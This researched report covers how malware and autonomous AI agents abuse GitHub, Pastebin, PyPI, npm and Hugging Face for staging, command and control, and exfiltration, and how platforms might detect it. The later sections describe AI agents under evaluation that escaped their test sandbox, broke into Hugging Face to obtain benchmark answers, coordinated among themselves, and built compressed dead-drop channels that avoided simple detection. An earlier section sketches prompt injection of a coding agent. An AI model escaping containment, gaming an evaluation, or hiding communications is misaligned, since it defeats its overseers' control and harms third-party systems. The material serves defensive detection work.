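# Detecting autonomous AI agents that abuse code hosts, paste sites and package registries

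## Code hosts, paste sites and registries as attack infrastructure

Code hosts, paste sites and package registries are public internet services where almost anyone can store and fetch data. Software development depends on them. Programmers keep projects on GitHub, share error messages through Pastebin, and install other people's code from PyPI or npm, mostly with tools that download it automatically. Attackers use the same services as free hosting for malicious programs, instructions to machines they have broken into, and stolen files. Autonomous AI agents did the same in 2026, most visibly in July, when agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

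Abuse is hard to detect because the individual operations, such as uploading a file, editing a page or downloading a package, are ordinary uses of these services. Whether an upload is abuse depends on who made it and why, which the platform's operators often don't know.

### What the platforms do and who can write to them

A code host stores software projects, called repositories, and a history of every change. Anyone can read a public repository, but writing to a code host requires an account. Accounts are easy to get on GitHub, where *Flying Under the Radar* (2024), a study of GitHub abuse by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes minimal vetting and no credit card requirement. GitHub also offers "gists", small snippets that don't need a full project. A secret gist does not appear in search or in GitHub's public listing, but anyone with the link can open it. Model hubs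 such as Hugging Face work the same way, but store models and datasets instead of programs.

Paste sites often let visitors post text and get a link to it without creating an account, so the platform may have little more than an IP address to connect the text to a person.

Publishing to a package registry requires an account, and PyPI, the registry for Python, rejects registrations from email addresses it identifies as disposable. But a single install command fetches the named package and all its dependencies, and some of that code can run during installation. A malicious package can therefore reach a machine without anyone looking at it.

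Request-capture services such as webhook.site are also convenient for collecting stolen data. They give a developer a temporary web address and record whatever anyone sends to it. Developers use them to test whether their programs send the right messages.

Cost is part of the appeal for attackers, since a free account replaces a rented server. Recorded Future also lists high uptime, encryption managed by the platform, and most companies' inability to block GitHub, which their own developers need. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attacker techniques called ATT&CK, adds in *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) that machines on a victim's network were probably talking to these services before the break-in, and that the firewall may already have a rule that lets the traffic through.

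Malicious agents can also hide in the sheer volume of activity on these sites. PyPI (2025) counted 2.56 trillion requests in 2025, about 81,000 a second. On GitHub, AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Monthly commits (saved changes) rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, which Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* attributes to AI-generated code. An account that commits every few seconds all night would once have looked odd, but now it probably looks like ordinary customer activity.

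Using these services also has drawbacks for attackers. GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than 100 MB and has teams that look for abuse. Anyone can also see what an attacker stores in a public repository. Recorded Future cites a 2023 mistake by APT37, a North Korean hacking group, that revealed previously unknown targets and methods.

### Staging, command and control, and exfiltration

Staging means placing tools or malicious code on a service so that they can be fetched later in an attack. Recorded Future describes a January 2023 campaign in which victims opened a malicious Excel spreadsheet. It unpacked a small program that downloaded the real payload, a remote-control tool called BitRAT, from a GitHub account that seemed to exist for no other purpose. Storing the payload separately keeps the lure small and lets the attacker replace the payload without sending out a new lure. It also puts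 the payload on the platform before the victim's machine requests it. MITRE's *Stage Capabilities* (2021) warns that much of this preparation happens where the target organisation cannot see it, which leaves the platform with the best chance of catching it early.

Command and control (C2) is the channel an attacker uses to send instructions to compromised machines and receive their replies. Lazarus, another North Korean group, ran such a channel through GitHub in a campaign that researchers analysed in January 2022. Its malware carried a GitHub username, a repository name and an access token (a string that a program presents instead of a password). The malware fetched modules from one place in the account, ran them, and saved the output to another in files named after the time of each run. The attacker's computer never had to contact the victim's. These files also gave GitHub a dated record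 of the replies.

A dead drop is a public page or file where one party leaves data for another to collect. MITRE's *Web Service* (2020) records, in its entry on dead drops, that PlugX, a long-lived family of spying malware, reads a Pastebin page to find the current address of its control server. If defenders take that server down, the attacker puts a new address on the page and the infected machines connect to it. MITRE's term "dead drop resolver" covers only pages of this kind, which point to further infrastructure, but the everyday sense of "dead drop" is wider. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), quotes at length from Hugging Face's account of the July 2026 intrusion, which uses "dead-drop" for datasets that carried the output of commands back to the agent. In ATT&CK's terms, that is closer to two-way command and control.

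Exfiltration is moving stolen data out of a victim's systems. In March 2023 Kimsuky, another North Korean group, appears to have uploaded data about its victims to a GitHub repository as log files.

The ATT&CK names are useful for searching incident reports, where they often stand in for a description:

| Abuse | ATT&CK technique | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | Stage Capabilities: Upload Malware | T1608.001 |
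| Dead drop that holds a server's address | Web Service: Dead Drop Resolver | T1102.001 |
| Command and control, both directions | Web Service: Bidirectional Communication | T1102.002 |
| Command and control, instructions only | Web Service: One-Way Communication | T1102.003 |
| Exfiltration to a code host | Exfiltration Over Web Service: Exfiltration to Code Repository | T1567.001 |
| Exfiltration to a paste site | Exfiltration Over Web Service: Exfiltration to Text Storage Sites | T1567.003 |
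| Exfiltration to a request-capture service | Exfiltration Over Web Service: Exfiltration Over Webhook | T1567.004 |

### What each party can see

The platform has the fullest view of the channel. It receives every upload and can log the account or token used, the source IP address and the time. Its access logs can also show who fetched the file afterwards. A code host's edit history usually keeps earlier versions, so it often still contains instructions that the attacker has overwritten. If malware on forty machines in forty companies reads the same paste every ten minutes, the paste site can see all forty machines, while each company can see only its own. Recorded Future lists this visibility as a drawback of GitHub for attackers, who probably reveal more about their infrastructure and victims to GitHub than they would to anyone by running their own servers.

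The platform lacks context for what it stores. A line of text containing a server address might be a configuration file, a student's exercise or a pointer for malware, and Recorded Future doubts that an operator can tell which without other information. If the attacker encrypts a file before uploading it, the platform cannot read the contents. The internet address may also mislead, because it may belong to a rented cloud machine or a third party's compromised system.

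Encryption hides the content of connections from the victim's network, so a firewall can record little more than that a machine sent 40 MB to GitHub, unless the company decrypts its staff's traffic for inspection. The machine itself can also log which program started, which files it opened, and which connection it made next. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), in its guidance on code hosts, recommends looking for that sequence, for instance a command-line tool that reads large files and immediately sends data to a repository. The guidance on paste sites in MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2023) adds unexpected reads of the clipboard. The platform receives none of this evidence. MITRE also suggests watching for uploads outside normal working hours, but this is less useful in offices where agents legitimately work through the night.

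If an AI agent's model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can also hold the instructions the agent received, the text it generated before each decision, and every command it issued. These records are often the only evidence of whether a person asked for the upload. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had a log of more than 17,000 actions by its intruder but still did not know which model was behind them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts that OpenAI identified the model five days later. If the intruder had been a downloadable model on an attacker's own hardware, no developer would have had these records.

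Outsiders can see whatever is public, and that sometimes reveals a lot. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* catalogues 547 objects in two public repositories that the same agent had used as dead drops. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of them.

### Autonomous agents, and three ways they become a problem

An autonomous agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. The model receives a goal and a description of the tools it may use, then produces a command. Surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops it. An ordinary bot, such as a machine account that updates a project's dependencies, follows a script and does much the same thing every day. An agent may take different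 steps each time, so its past activity is a weaker guide to what it will do next.

The boundary between ordinary malware and autonomous agents is blurry. MITRE's *Web Service* (2020), in the entry on two-way channels, lists LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model hosted through Hugging Face to write Windows commands and then runs them. The malware's author chose the task, which is to collect system information and documents from particular folders, so LAMEHUG is some way short of an agent that picks its own next step.

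An agent can abuse a platform because an attacker directs it. MITRE gives the example of a campaign, uncovered by Anthropic, in which the attacker had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarise the stolen data. The attacker then reviewed and approved the summary before the data was exfiltrated. A person still made one of the decisions, so autonomy in such cases is a matter of degree.

An agent can also exceed its task even when no attacker is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's models were taking a security test when they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers, though nobody had told them to attack it.

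An attacker can also hijack a legitimate agent through text that it reads, which is called prompt injection. A language model takes in its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it does not reliably keep the two apart. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might open the bug report, find a stranger's instruction in the comments to post the project's passwords to a paste site, and comply. The agent, its owner and its account are all legitimate in this case.

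These cases can leave identical traces on the platform, such as a new file, a burst of requests, or a token used at an odd moment, but they call for different responses. Closing an account that a criminal opened hurts nobody else. When an agent has exceeded its task, the quickest remedy is to call whoever is running it, because they can stop the run and have the logs. The owner of a hijacked agent is a victim who needs new tokens and a warning, and will be justifiably angry to lose the account. If a detector only outputs "abusive", someone still has to work out which case it is and how to respond.

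### Why rare abuse defeats good detectors

Three numbers describe a detector's performance. Recall, $R$, is the share of abusive items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate, $F$, is the share of legitimate items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive, and it matters most to whoever has to act on the flags.

Precision depends on $R$ and $F$, but also on the base rate $b$, the share of all items that are abusive before any detector looks at them. Out of every $N$ items, $bN$ are abusive and the detector flags $bRN$ of those. The other $(1-b)N$ are legitimate, and it flags $(1-b)FN$ of them by mistake. Divide the correct flags by all the flags and $N$ cancels:

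$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 automated accounts, 100 of them abusive, so that $b$ is 0.01%. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, for a precision of about 8%. About eleven out of every twelve flagged accounts are innocent, and if the platform suspends flagged accounts automatically, it breaks working software for about a thousand people.

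To reach 50% precision, wrong flags must be no more numerous than correct ones, which means $F = bR/(1-b)$, or about 0.009%. That is one mistake in roughly 11,000 legitimate accounts. With recall held at 90%, the numbers run as follows:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | about 90 | 50% |
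| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Better recall barely helps. A detector that caught all 100 abusive accounts, with $F$ still at 0.1%, would have a precision of 9%.

Raising the base rate greatly improves precision. Suppose a quick first check could narrow the million accounts to 10,000 that still included all 100 abusive ones. Then $b$ is 1%, and the same detector reaches 90% precision. Actual precision would probably be somewhat lower, because the legitimate accounts that remain after the first check are the ones that most resemble abusive accounts, and the detector is likely to misclassify a larger share of them. Still, the improvement is a strong reason to check accounts in stages.

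The number of false flags also depends on what the platform checks. PyPI took in more than 3.9 million new files in 2025. A scanner that checked each file once, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would wrongly flag about 3,900 files a year, or eleven a day, which a small team could review. PyPI also handles 81,000 requests a second, and checking each one at the same error rate would produce about seven million false flags a day. A detector that works well on uploads can therefore be useless on downloads, unless the platform first groups requests by account or address and evaluates each group as a whole.

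A platform can measure its precision by reviewing the accounts it has flagged. Recall is harder to measure because the abusive accounts the detector missed are unlabeled and mixed in with legitimate ones. For the same reason, nobody knows the true value of $b$.

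## How human attackers have used these platforms

Researchers can also count abuse by collecting malware and checking which platforms it contacts. Reports on individual campaigns show how each kind of abuse works and what traces it leaves.

### Counting abuse from the malware's side

Recorded Future's *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023) covers more than 400 malware families (groups of closely related programs) from 2021 and 2022. A quarter of them used a legitimate internet service as part of their infrastructure. The services included messaging apps, cloud storage and social media as well as code hosts. Most of the families came from the company's sandbox, a system that runs suspicious files in isolation, so unrecognised malware is missing. The company also left out ransomware and cryptocurrency miners.

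| Use of a legitimate service | Share of the families that used one |
|---|---|
| Exfiltration | 47% |
| Two-way command and control | 29% |
| Payload delivery | 27% |
| Dead drop holding a server's address | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one family can do several of these things. Exfiltration is the most common use, largely because many password-stealing programs send what they collect through Telegram or Discord.

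The pattern differs on GitHub. Recorded Future's January 2024 study, which covered only GitHub, ranked payload delivery first and called dead drops common, but found relatively little two-way command traffic or exfiltration. It gave no percentages for these uses, but it did sort samples from March to November 2023 by the part of GitHub they contacted. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Experts Urge IT to Lock Down GitHub Services*, 40% used GitHub Raw, which returns a file without the web page around it, 35% used GitHub Objects, a network for distributing files, and 14% used GitHub Pages, which hosts simple websites. So attackers mostly used GitHub for downloads. Recorded Future suspects they rarely exfiltrate data to it because posting data looks more suspicious than reading it, and because GitHub limits file sizes.

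In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Yao, Fuller and colleagues examined individual malware samples. Old malware is hard to study in an ordinary sandbox because the page it depends on is often gone, so the program requests the page, receives nothing and stops. The team's tool, Marsea, supplies a placeholder for the missing reply. When the program checks the reply, for instance for a certain word, Marsea follows both possible outcomes. It also tracks how the program uses the placeholder, which shows that the page was delivering a payload if the program writes the placeholder to a file and runs it, or that the page was a dead drop if the program uses the placeholder as the address of a new connection.

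This tracking also separates abuse from harmless contact. Malware often connects to a popular website just to check its internet connection, and ignores the reply. The security company Netskope gave the team 7,000 samples that it suspected of abusing web services, and 32% of them only made this check. A detector that counted every connection between malware and a platform as abuse would have misclassified all of those.

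Yao and colleagues tested Marsea on 20 samples that they had analyzed by hand and that contained 43 instances of abuse. Marsea found 40 of them and reported two false positives, while simply running the samples revealed five.

Marsea identified 893 samples that abused web services, out of 10,000 analyzed. They belonged to 97 families and used 29 services. Netskope had preselected 7,000 of the 10,000 samples, so these figures don't show how common the practice was. The other 3,000 were a better guide because the team drew them at random from VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files for checking, with 1,000 from each year. The number of samples that relied only on web services, with no server run by the attacker, rose from 53 in 2020 to 141 in 2021 and 173 in 2022.

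The team also measured how long attackers went unnoticed. On average, malware first appeared on VirusTotal 253 days after the page or file it used was created. The average was 583 days for GitHub and 118 for Pastebin. Attackers kept updating their GitHub files for an average of 173 days after that first appearance, which suggests they felt little pressure to move. About 48% of the 893 samples still had live content when the study began. Platforms had removed half of the malicious content by the time the paper went to print. Georgia Tech, where most of the team worked, later put the figure at 79.8% (2023).

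*Enhanced Web Application Security Through Proactive Dead Drop Resolver Remediation* (Fuller, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes VADER, a tool for finding dead drops. A platform usually can't recognise a dead drop because it doesn't know how the malware will decode the text. VADER extracts the decoding method from the malware and tries it on other pages. Georgia Tech reports that 8,906 of 100,000 malware samples used dead drops, and that those samples yielded seven decoding methods. With these methods, VADER found 72 more dead drops on 11 platforms, which led to 67 new server addresses. Platforms have removed 43 of the 72.

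*The Growing Abuse of GitHub and GitLab in Phishing Campaigns* (Malimban, 2026) has the most recent figures. It covers phishing email campaigns that the email-security company Cofense saw between 2021 and 2025. The number of campaigns rose every year, and 45% of the five-year total were in 2025. GitHub accounted for 95% of the campaigns and GitLab for 5%. Of all the campaigns, 42% aimed to deliver malware, and the rest tried to steal passwords through fake login pages. Cofense only counted campaigns that reached its customers, so some of the increase could reflect changes in who those customers were. But the increase fits the growth that Yao and colleagues found in their random samples.

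### Payload delivery

In March 2023 a researcher known as @iamdeadlyz exposed a fake video game called PureLand, one of the cases in Recorded Future's GitHub study. Victims entered an access code on the game's website and downloaded a program from Dropbox. The program read a GitHub address from a Pastebin page, downloaded an archive from that address and unpacked it with a password. The archive contained RedLine, a program that steals passwords.

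None of the three platforms hosted every part of the attack. Pastebin had only a link to GitHub, and GitHub had an archive it couldn't open. Malimban describes the same problem in phishing campaigns, where the archive's password is in an email that the code host doesn't receive.

Attackers can also use the repository itself as bait. In October 2022, researchers at Leiden University reported thousands of GitHub repositories offering fake demonstrations of security flaws. Security testers routinely download such programs, and the researchers put the risk of getting malware instead of a real demonstration at up to 10.3%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Banana Squad’s Stealthy GitHub Malware Campaign Targets Devs* describes a similar, later scheme in which a group called Banana Squad used 67 repositories of supposed hacking tools. The group put long runs of spaces in front of the malicious code to push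 it out of view on GitHub's web page. A program reading the file would still detect the code, and a line with hundreds of spaces in the middle is unusual enough to flag.

### Dead drops and hidden commands

The attack on 3CX, a maker of business telephone software, was discovered in March 2023. It used icon files in a GitHub repository as a dead drop. Each file had a dollar sign and extra text after the image data. The malware downloaded the files, then decoded and decrypted the text to get the address of its command server. Researchers have attributed the attack to Lazarus, the North Korean group whose two-way GitHub channel had been discovered the year before.

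Drokbk, malware that Secureworks described in December 2022, uses a dead drop that survives the loss of its account. The malware searches GitHub for a repository with a particular name, under any account, and reads the address of the attacker's server from the README, the text file that introduces a project. If GitHub closes the account, the attacker can open another and create a repository with the same name, so closing accounts one at a time achieves little. But GitHub can presumably see the searches, and few legitimate users would repeatedly look up an obscure repository name from unrelated machines.

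Some attackers put commands on the page itself instead of using a separate server. In 2019 the security company Trend Micro found malware called SLUB that read a GitHub gist and ran only the lines that began with a caret and ended with a dollar sign. The malware posted the results to a private Slack channel. SLUB's author could not send a command to just one victim, so every infected machine ran every command.

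In late 2023, the software-security company ReversingLabs made two related finds. The first was a set of PyPI packages that posed as tools for handling network connections. Each contained an encoded string that its author had labelled as telemetry, or usage data, but that was really the address of a secret gist. The package's installation script fetched the gist, decoded the text and ran it as Python commands. A secret gist was useful because it is hard to find, since it doesn't appear even on its author's profile page.

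The second was a package called easyhttprequest. It copied a GitHub repository to the victim's machine and read the message on the latest commit. If the message began with a certain string, the package was supposed to decode the rest and run it. The repository was a copy of a legitimate networking project, so a scan of its files would probably have found nothing wrong. The package did not work because its code checked a variable with the wrong name, and the repository did not yet contain such a message. ReversingLabs couldn't tell whether the naming error was deliberate.

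Repositories can hold text in many places besides files. Recorded Future warns that a seemingly empty repository can hold a payload in its description. The Hacker News' *GitHub to Evade Detection* (2023) reports that by December 2023, ReversingLabs researcher Karlo Zanki was seeing malware authors turn to GitHub more often.

### Two-way command traffic in the 2026 shortcut-file campaign

On 2 April 2026 the security company Fortinet described a campaign against organisations in South Korea that used GitHub for command and control. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers were probably North Korean and used phishing emails to send Windows shortcuts, small files that normally open a program or document. When a victim clicked one, a PDF appeared as a distraction while a script ran in the background. The script first looked for signs that it was running on an analyst's virtual machine.

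VPNCentral's *North Korea-linked hackers hide phishing command traffic inside GitHub* describes malware that, on an ordinary machine, set up a hidden task that ran about every 30 minutes. The malware collected system information and uploaded it to GitHub. The attackers kept their material in private repositories.

Using a private repository removes one drawback of GitHub for attackers, because outside researchers can't find it by searching. But the malware needs a credential to access the repository, and anyone who analyzes the malware may recover it. GitHub can also see which IP addresses use that credential, and it can spot half-hourly requests in its logs whether the repository is public or private.

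Paganini (2026), in *Phishing LNK files and GitHub C2 power new DPRK cyber attacks*, quotes Fortinet as tracing the shortcut files back to 2024. Early versions contained more metadata and simpler disguises, and Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Used as Covert Channel in Multi-Stage Malware Campaign* reports that researchers used these to connect the files to older campaigns. The attackers later improved the part that victims and antivirus programs see by putting the decoding instructions and the encoded payload inside the shortcut itself, but they kept GitHub as the channel.

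### Exfiltration to Hugging Face

In April 2026 an attacker used Hugging Face to deliver malware and to store the data it stole. The attack began with an npm package called js-logger-pack, which Satou (2026) examined for the software-security company JFrog in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*. The package contained a plausible, harmless tool for recording a program's activity, along with a malicious script that ran automatically after installation. The script started a second process so that the installation appeared to finish normally. That process then downloaded one of four programs from a public Hugging Face repository, depending on the victim's operating system and processor.

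All four contained the same malware. It recorded keystrokes, monitored the clipboard and waited for commands from a control server. It also checked a version file in the Hugging Face repository and replaced itself when the version number increased. In a public commit message there, the attacker mentioned support for uploading folders to Hugging Face, which revealed the malware's next feature.

To steal a folder, the attacker sent the malware a Hugging Face username and token along with the folder's location. The malware compressed the folder and used Hugging Face's software library to upload it to a private dataset, which it named after the infected machine and the folder. If an upload failed, the malware tried again later. Once the upload was complete, it notified the control server.

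The attacker's server handled only short messages, while Hugging Face stored most of the stolen data. From the victim's network, the upload looked like a developer saving a dataset. But Hugging Face could see one account creating private datasets with machine-generated names, probably from many unrelated addresses.

The campaign continued after it was exposed. SafeDep, another software-security company, had first described the package on 15 April, a week before JFrog. SafeDep's *Inside MicrosoftSystem64* (2026) traces it through 29 versions, from a harmless test to a full data stealer. On 28 May, SafeDep found that the Hugging Face token embedded in the malware still worked. By then the method had spread to other packages. Daily Security Review's *DPRK npm Packages Use Hugging Face to Exfiltrate Developer Credentials* covers a set of npm packages that OX Security disclosed on 22 May and linked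 to North Korea. These packages also used Hugging Face to deliver the payload and receive stolen passwords.

### The Shai-Hulud worms

A worm is malware that spreads by itself. The Shai-Hulud worms spread through npm by stealing the tokens that developers use to publish packages.

The first appeared in mid-September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, a script searched the machine for passwords and tokens. If it found a working npm token, it looked up the other packages the developer maintained, added itself to them and published new versions. Other people's tools then installed those versions, and the process repeated. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported more than 500 compromised packages.

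The worm also searched for GitHub tokens. When it found one, it created a public repository called "Shai-Hulud" on the victim's account and saved the stolen credentials there in encoded form. It also published copies of some victims' private repositories with the description "Shai-Hulud Migration". In some projects, it added an automated task that sent secrets to webhook.site, a request-capture service.

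Publishing stolen passwords in a public repository has advantages for the attacker. The worm already holds the victim's token, so the attacker doesn't need to open an account that GitHub could close. The repository belongs to a real developer with a normal history. Because it is public, the attacker can collect the data without logging in, and GitHub sees only an anonymous download among many others. The disadvantage is that anyone else, including other criminals, can collect it too.

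A second version arrived on 24 November 2025. It ran before installation instead of after, so it could work even if the installation failed. It gave its repositories random names but the same description, "Sha1-Hulud: The Second Coming", with the digit 1 in place of an i. The cloud-security company Wiz counted more than 25,000 of these repositories.

The worm relied on the description to find these repositories. When it reached a machine without a usable GitHub token, it searched GitHub for the phrase and took a token from another victim's repository. One company's secrets could therefore end up in a stranger's account. A platform that warned only the owner of each repository would have missed some of the people whose secrets were exposed.

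GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Ml-Toolkit-Ts package* (2026) dates one wave of the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign to 19 May 2026. An attacker took over an npm maintainer's account and used it to publish malicious code, as part of a coordinated burst of releases aimed at charting and data visualisation packages. GitLab advised anyone affected to go back to earlier versions and replace all their credentials.

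Checking the publisher's reputation would not have stopped any of these waves, because the publishers were real maintainers. But their behaviour changed suddenly. A developer who normally releases one package a month doesn't usually release new versions of 20 packages within a few minutes.

### Paste sites

Attackers mainly use Pastebin to host text that malware reads. In a 2023 study, Recorded Future classed it as cloud storage and found it accounted for 26.4% of the abuse in that category, slightly ahead of Google Drive. Half of the cases involved programs that give an attacker remote access to a machine. Most used Pastebin as a dead drop or to deliver a payload. Paste.ee, a similar site, appeared far less often.

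Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in their malware samples. Twenty-five used a Pastebin page to find another server, and 26 read text from a Pastebin page for their own use, such as commands or a decryption key. Five more saved the text to a file, usually as a configuration. They recorded no cases of malware uploading stolen data to Pastebin. MITRE lists exfiltration to paste sites as a technique, so it does happen, but it seems to be less common.

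In one of the team's cases, the Zusy malware used a paste that contained only the settings for a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's machine. Someone posted the paste in December 2021, and the malware reached VirusTotal 21 days later. The paste was still online when the team began its research, and Pastebin removed it in response to the team's report.

Yao and colleagues estimated the number of victims from the view count that Pastebin displays for each paste. The Zusy paste had 796 views. Five other malicious pastes had 908,109 views between them, which accounts for nearly all of the 909,788 possible victims the team counted across six services. That total is probably far too high. One machine running malware that reads a page every ten minutes adds 144 views a day, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that repeat visits and web crawlers also add views. Still, 180,000 views of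 a short text that nothing else links to are a strong sign that software is reading it.

Security researchers used to collect new public pastes from Pastebin in bulk and search them for leaked passwords and malware. Pastebin made this harder in 2020. In April it removed its search function and withdrew bulk access, citing commercial abuse. In September it added password-protected pastes and pastes that delete themselves after one reading. Both have legitimate uses, such as sending a colleague a password, but they also keep the text from researchers.

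The changes don't affect every kind of abuse equally. A dead drop has to stay up for many machines to read, so a paste that disappears after one visit is useless for that purpose, though it would work well for handing stolen data to one recipient. Outsiders also kept some access, since Marsea could use a Pastebin interface to retrieve a known paste with its author, creation date and view count. Retrieving a paste whose address the malware has revealed is much easier than finding one that nobody has reported. Secret gists on GitHub are also hard to find, as the ReversingLabs case showed.

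### Traces that the campaigns share

Attackers have repeatedly used new, single-purpose accounts. The gist that ReversingLabs found belonged to an account that had no public projects and was created on the same day as the malicious package. In a campaign against people who manage advertising on Facebook, the attackers' GitHub accounts had names that followed a pattern, such as "sparta137" and "rebel137".

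More careful attackers avoid this. The Hugging Face account in the js-logger-pack case had six older repositories of sports and computer vision models, created two months earlier. The North Korean group APT37 used one GitHub repository for more than two years. The group regularly deleted its files, but researchers recovered them from the edit history and reconstructed its activity back to October 2020. The Shai-Hulud worms used their victims' accounts.

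A sudden change in an account's habits can be a sign of abuse, even when the account is old enough to look legitimate. Satou noticed that the older Hugging Face repositories all carried one author's name and email address, while the later malware commits carried those of an executive at an unrelated company. Anyone can enter any name in that field, and Satou concluded that the attacker was impersonating the executive. The name therefore did not identify the attacker, but the change was a good reason to investigate the account.

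Malicious repositories also tend to look neglected. Yao and colleagues compared GitHub repositories created by malware authors to legitimate ones that malware used. README files averaged 91 lines in the legitimate repositories and one line in the malicious ones. The owners' profiles differed less, at about 83% complete for legitimate repositories and 73% for malicious ones. The comparison covered only about a dozen repositories, and many legitimate repositories, such as those of students, also lack a README. A language model can now write a convincing README of that length in seconds, so this sign has probably lost much of its value.

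Attackers find it hard to avoid repeating themselves. BlueDelta, a Russian state-sponsored group, created several GitHub organisations and gave each a repository with the same name, which imitated the number of a Windows update. Recorded Future searched for that name and found more of these repositories. Yao and colleagues found four GitHub repositories, created on the same day under different identities, that all served one malware family. Malware has to find and recognise the text it should act on, so its author has to repeat something, such as a repository name, a marker at the start of a message or an encoding method. Once an analyst identifies the repeated element, the platform can search all its accounts for it.

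Encoded text is a weaker sign by itself, and its decoded content matters more than the encoding. Many of these campaigns used base64, which turns any data into ordinary letters and digits, but email attachments and images embedded in web pages use it too. ReversingLabs recognised the disguised gist address because its first few characters decoded to "http", and there is little reason to encode a web address.

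Attackers also commonly use several services together. In Recorded Future's 2023 data, 68.5% of the malware families that abused a legitimate service abused more than one. A program that reads a Pastebin page, downloads a file from GitHub and then contacts an unfamiliar server is much more suspicious than one that does any of these alone. Someone monitoring the victim's network can see the whole sequence, but Pastebin and GitHub each see only one request unless someone tells them about the rest.

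## The command channels agents built during the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test called ExploitGym, an academic collection of 898 real software vulnerabilities for a model to exploit. OpenAI had switched off its product safety filters to measure what the models could do without them. The agents apparently guessed that Hugging Face stored the solutions. They reached five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze of Hugging Face's 27 July report.

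The agents escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in its only route to the internet, a server that fetched software packages. The server's maker has since fixed the flaw. The agents then took over a code-testing service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, according to a Modal statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). They entered Hugging Face by uploading datasets with malicious settings, which made the company's processing machines disclose local files and later run commands. They then used stolen credentials to gain administrator rights on several internal clusters (groups of machines managed together).

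In August the independent evaluator METR (2026) reported that about 700 agents had taken part in the intrusion, whereas early accounts describe only one. According to METR, the 700 were among roughly 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages on an improvised board. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* places the board on a shared package server.

The agents sent their commands, tools and results through public services and never set up a server of their own for the attack. Outsiders later recovered much of that traffic. In *The Great Escape*, an analysis for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) calls the activity "fully traceable through public records". That is probably too strong, because the security company HiddenLayer could not decrypt a significant portion of the hundreds of agents' files it recovered.

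### One message from start to finish

The captured code-testing service, which Hugging Face calls the launchpad, had no direct network path into Hugging Face's clusters. An agent working from the launchpad and a compromised machine inside Hugging Face therefore had to leave messages for each other in places that both could reach. The agents developed a common format for this. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, describes how they packed a message, and ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) covers the receiving end. Suppose an agent wants a list of the files on a compromised machine:

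1. The agent writes the command, and a small program adds four labels. The type records whether the message is a command, a piece of program code or some output. The channel identifies the stream it belongs to. The sequence number gives its place among the parts of a longer message, and the checksum is a short value calculated from the contents, which will no longer match if anything goes missing.
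2. The program compresses the message and converts it to base64 text.
3. The program leaves the message on a public service, for instance in a Hugging Face dataset or at a request-capture address.
4. A process on the compromised machine keeps checking that place. When it finds something new, it puts the parts in order, verifies the checksum and looks at the type to determine what to do.
5. The process runs the command, packs the output in the same way and leaves it on a public service, which need not be the one that held the command. The agent collects the output and chooses its next step.

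The type label let one process handle commands, new tools and output from a single stream of text, so the agents did not need a separate place for each.

A working example of such a process survived by accident. OpenAI and Hugging Face had removed the evidence they knew of, but a public archive regularly copied the settings of Hugging Face datasets, where the agents had hidden programs. In *Public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace AI attack*, Kane, an AI safety researcher with no particular experience in security, describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to look for leftover evidence. Kane had results in about a day.

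One recovered program ran on a Hugging Face machine and requested the same small text file from a dataset every seven seconds for half an hour. It added the current time to the end of the address each time to avoid getting an old cached copy. If the file had changed, the program ran the command inside and sent the output to webhook.site, the request-capture service, along with a hash of the command (a short value calculated from its text). The hash let the agent match replies to commands without the sequence number used in the full format, which made this program simpler.

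Each half of the exchange left a distinct trace. One of Hugging Face's own machines requested the same file from Hugging Face up to about 250 times in half an hour, using URLs that differed only in the timestamp at the end. Webhook.site received compressed data at a URL that included the sending machine's name. Each machine's first message began with the word "BEACON", but a simple text search would have missed it because the data was compressed.

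Kane is 99% sure, on good evidence, that these files came from the intrusion. Some dataset settings have the same unusual names that Hugging Face published, and one program contains the address of OpenAI's internal package server. Kane also suspects that the recovered programs are only a few of many near-copies, so they show how one version worked but not how common it was. The archive had gone offline by 9 August.

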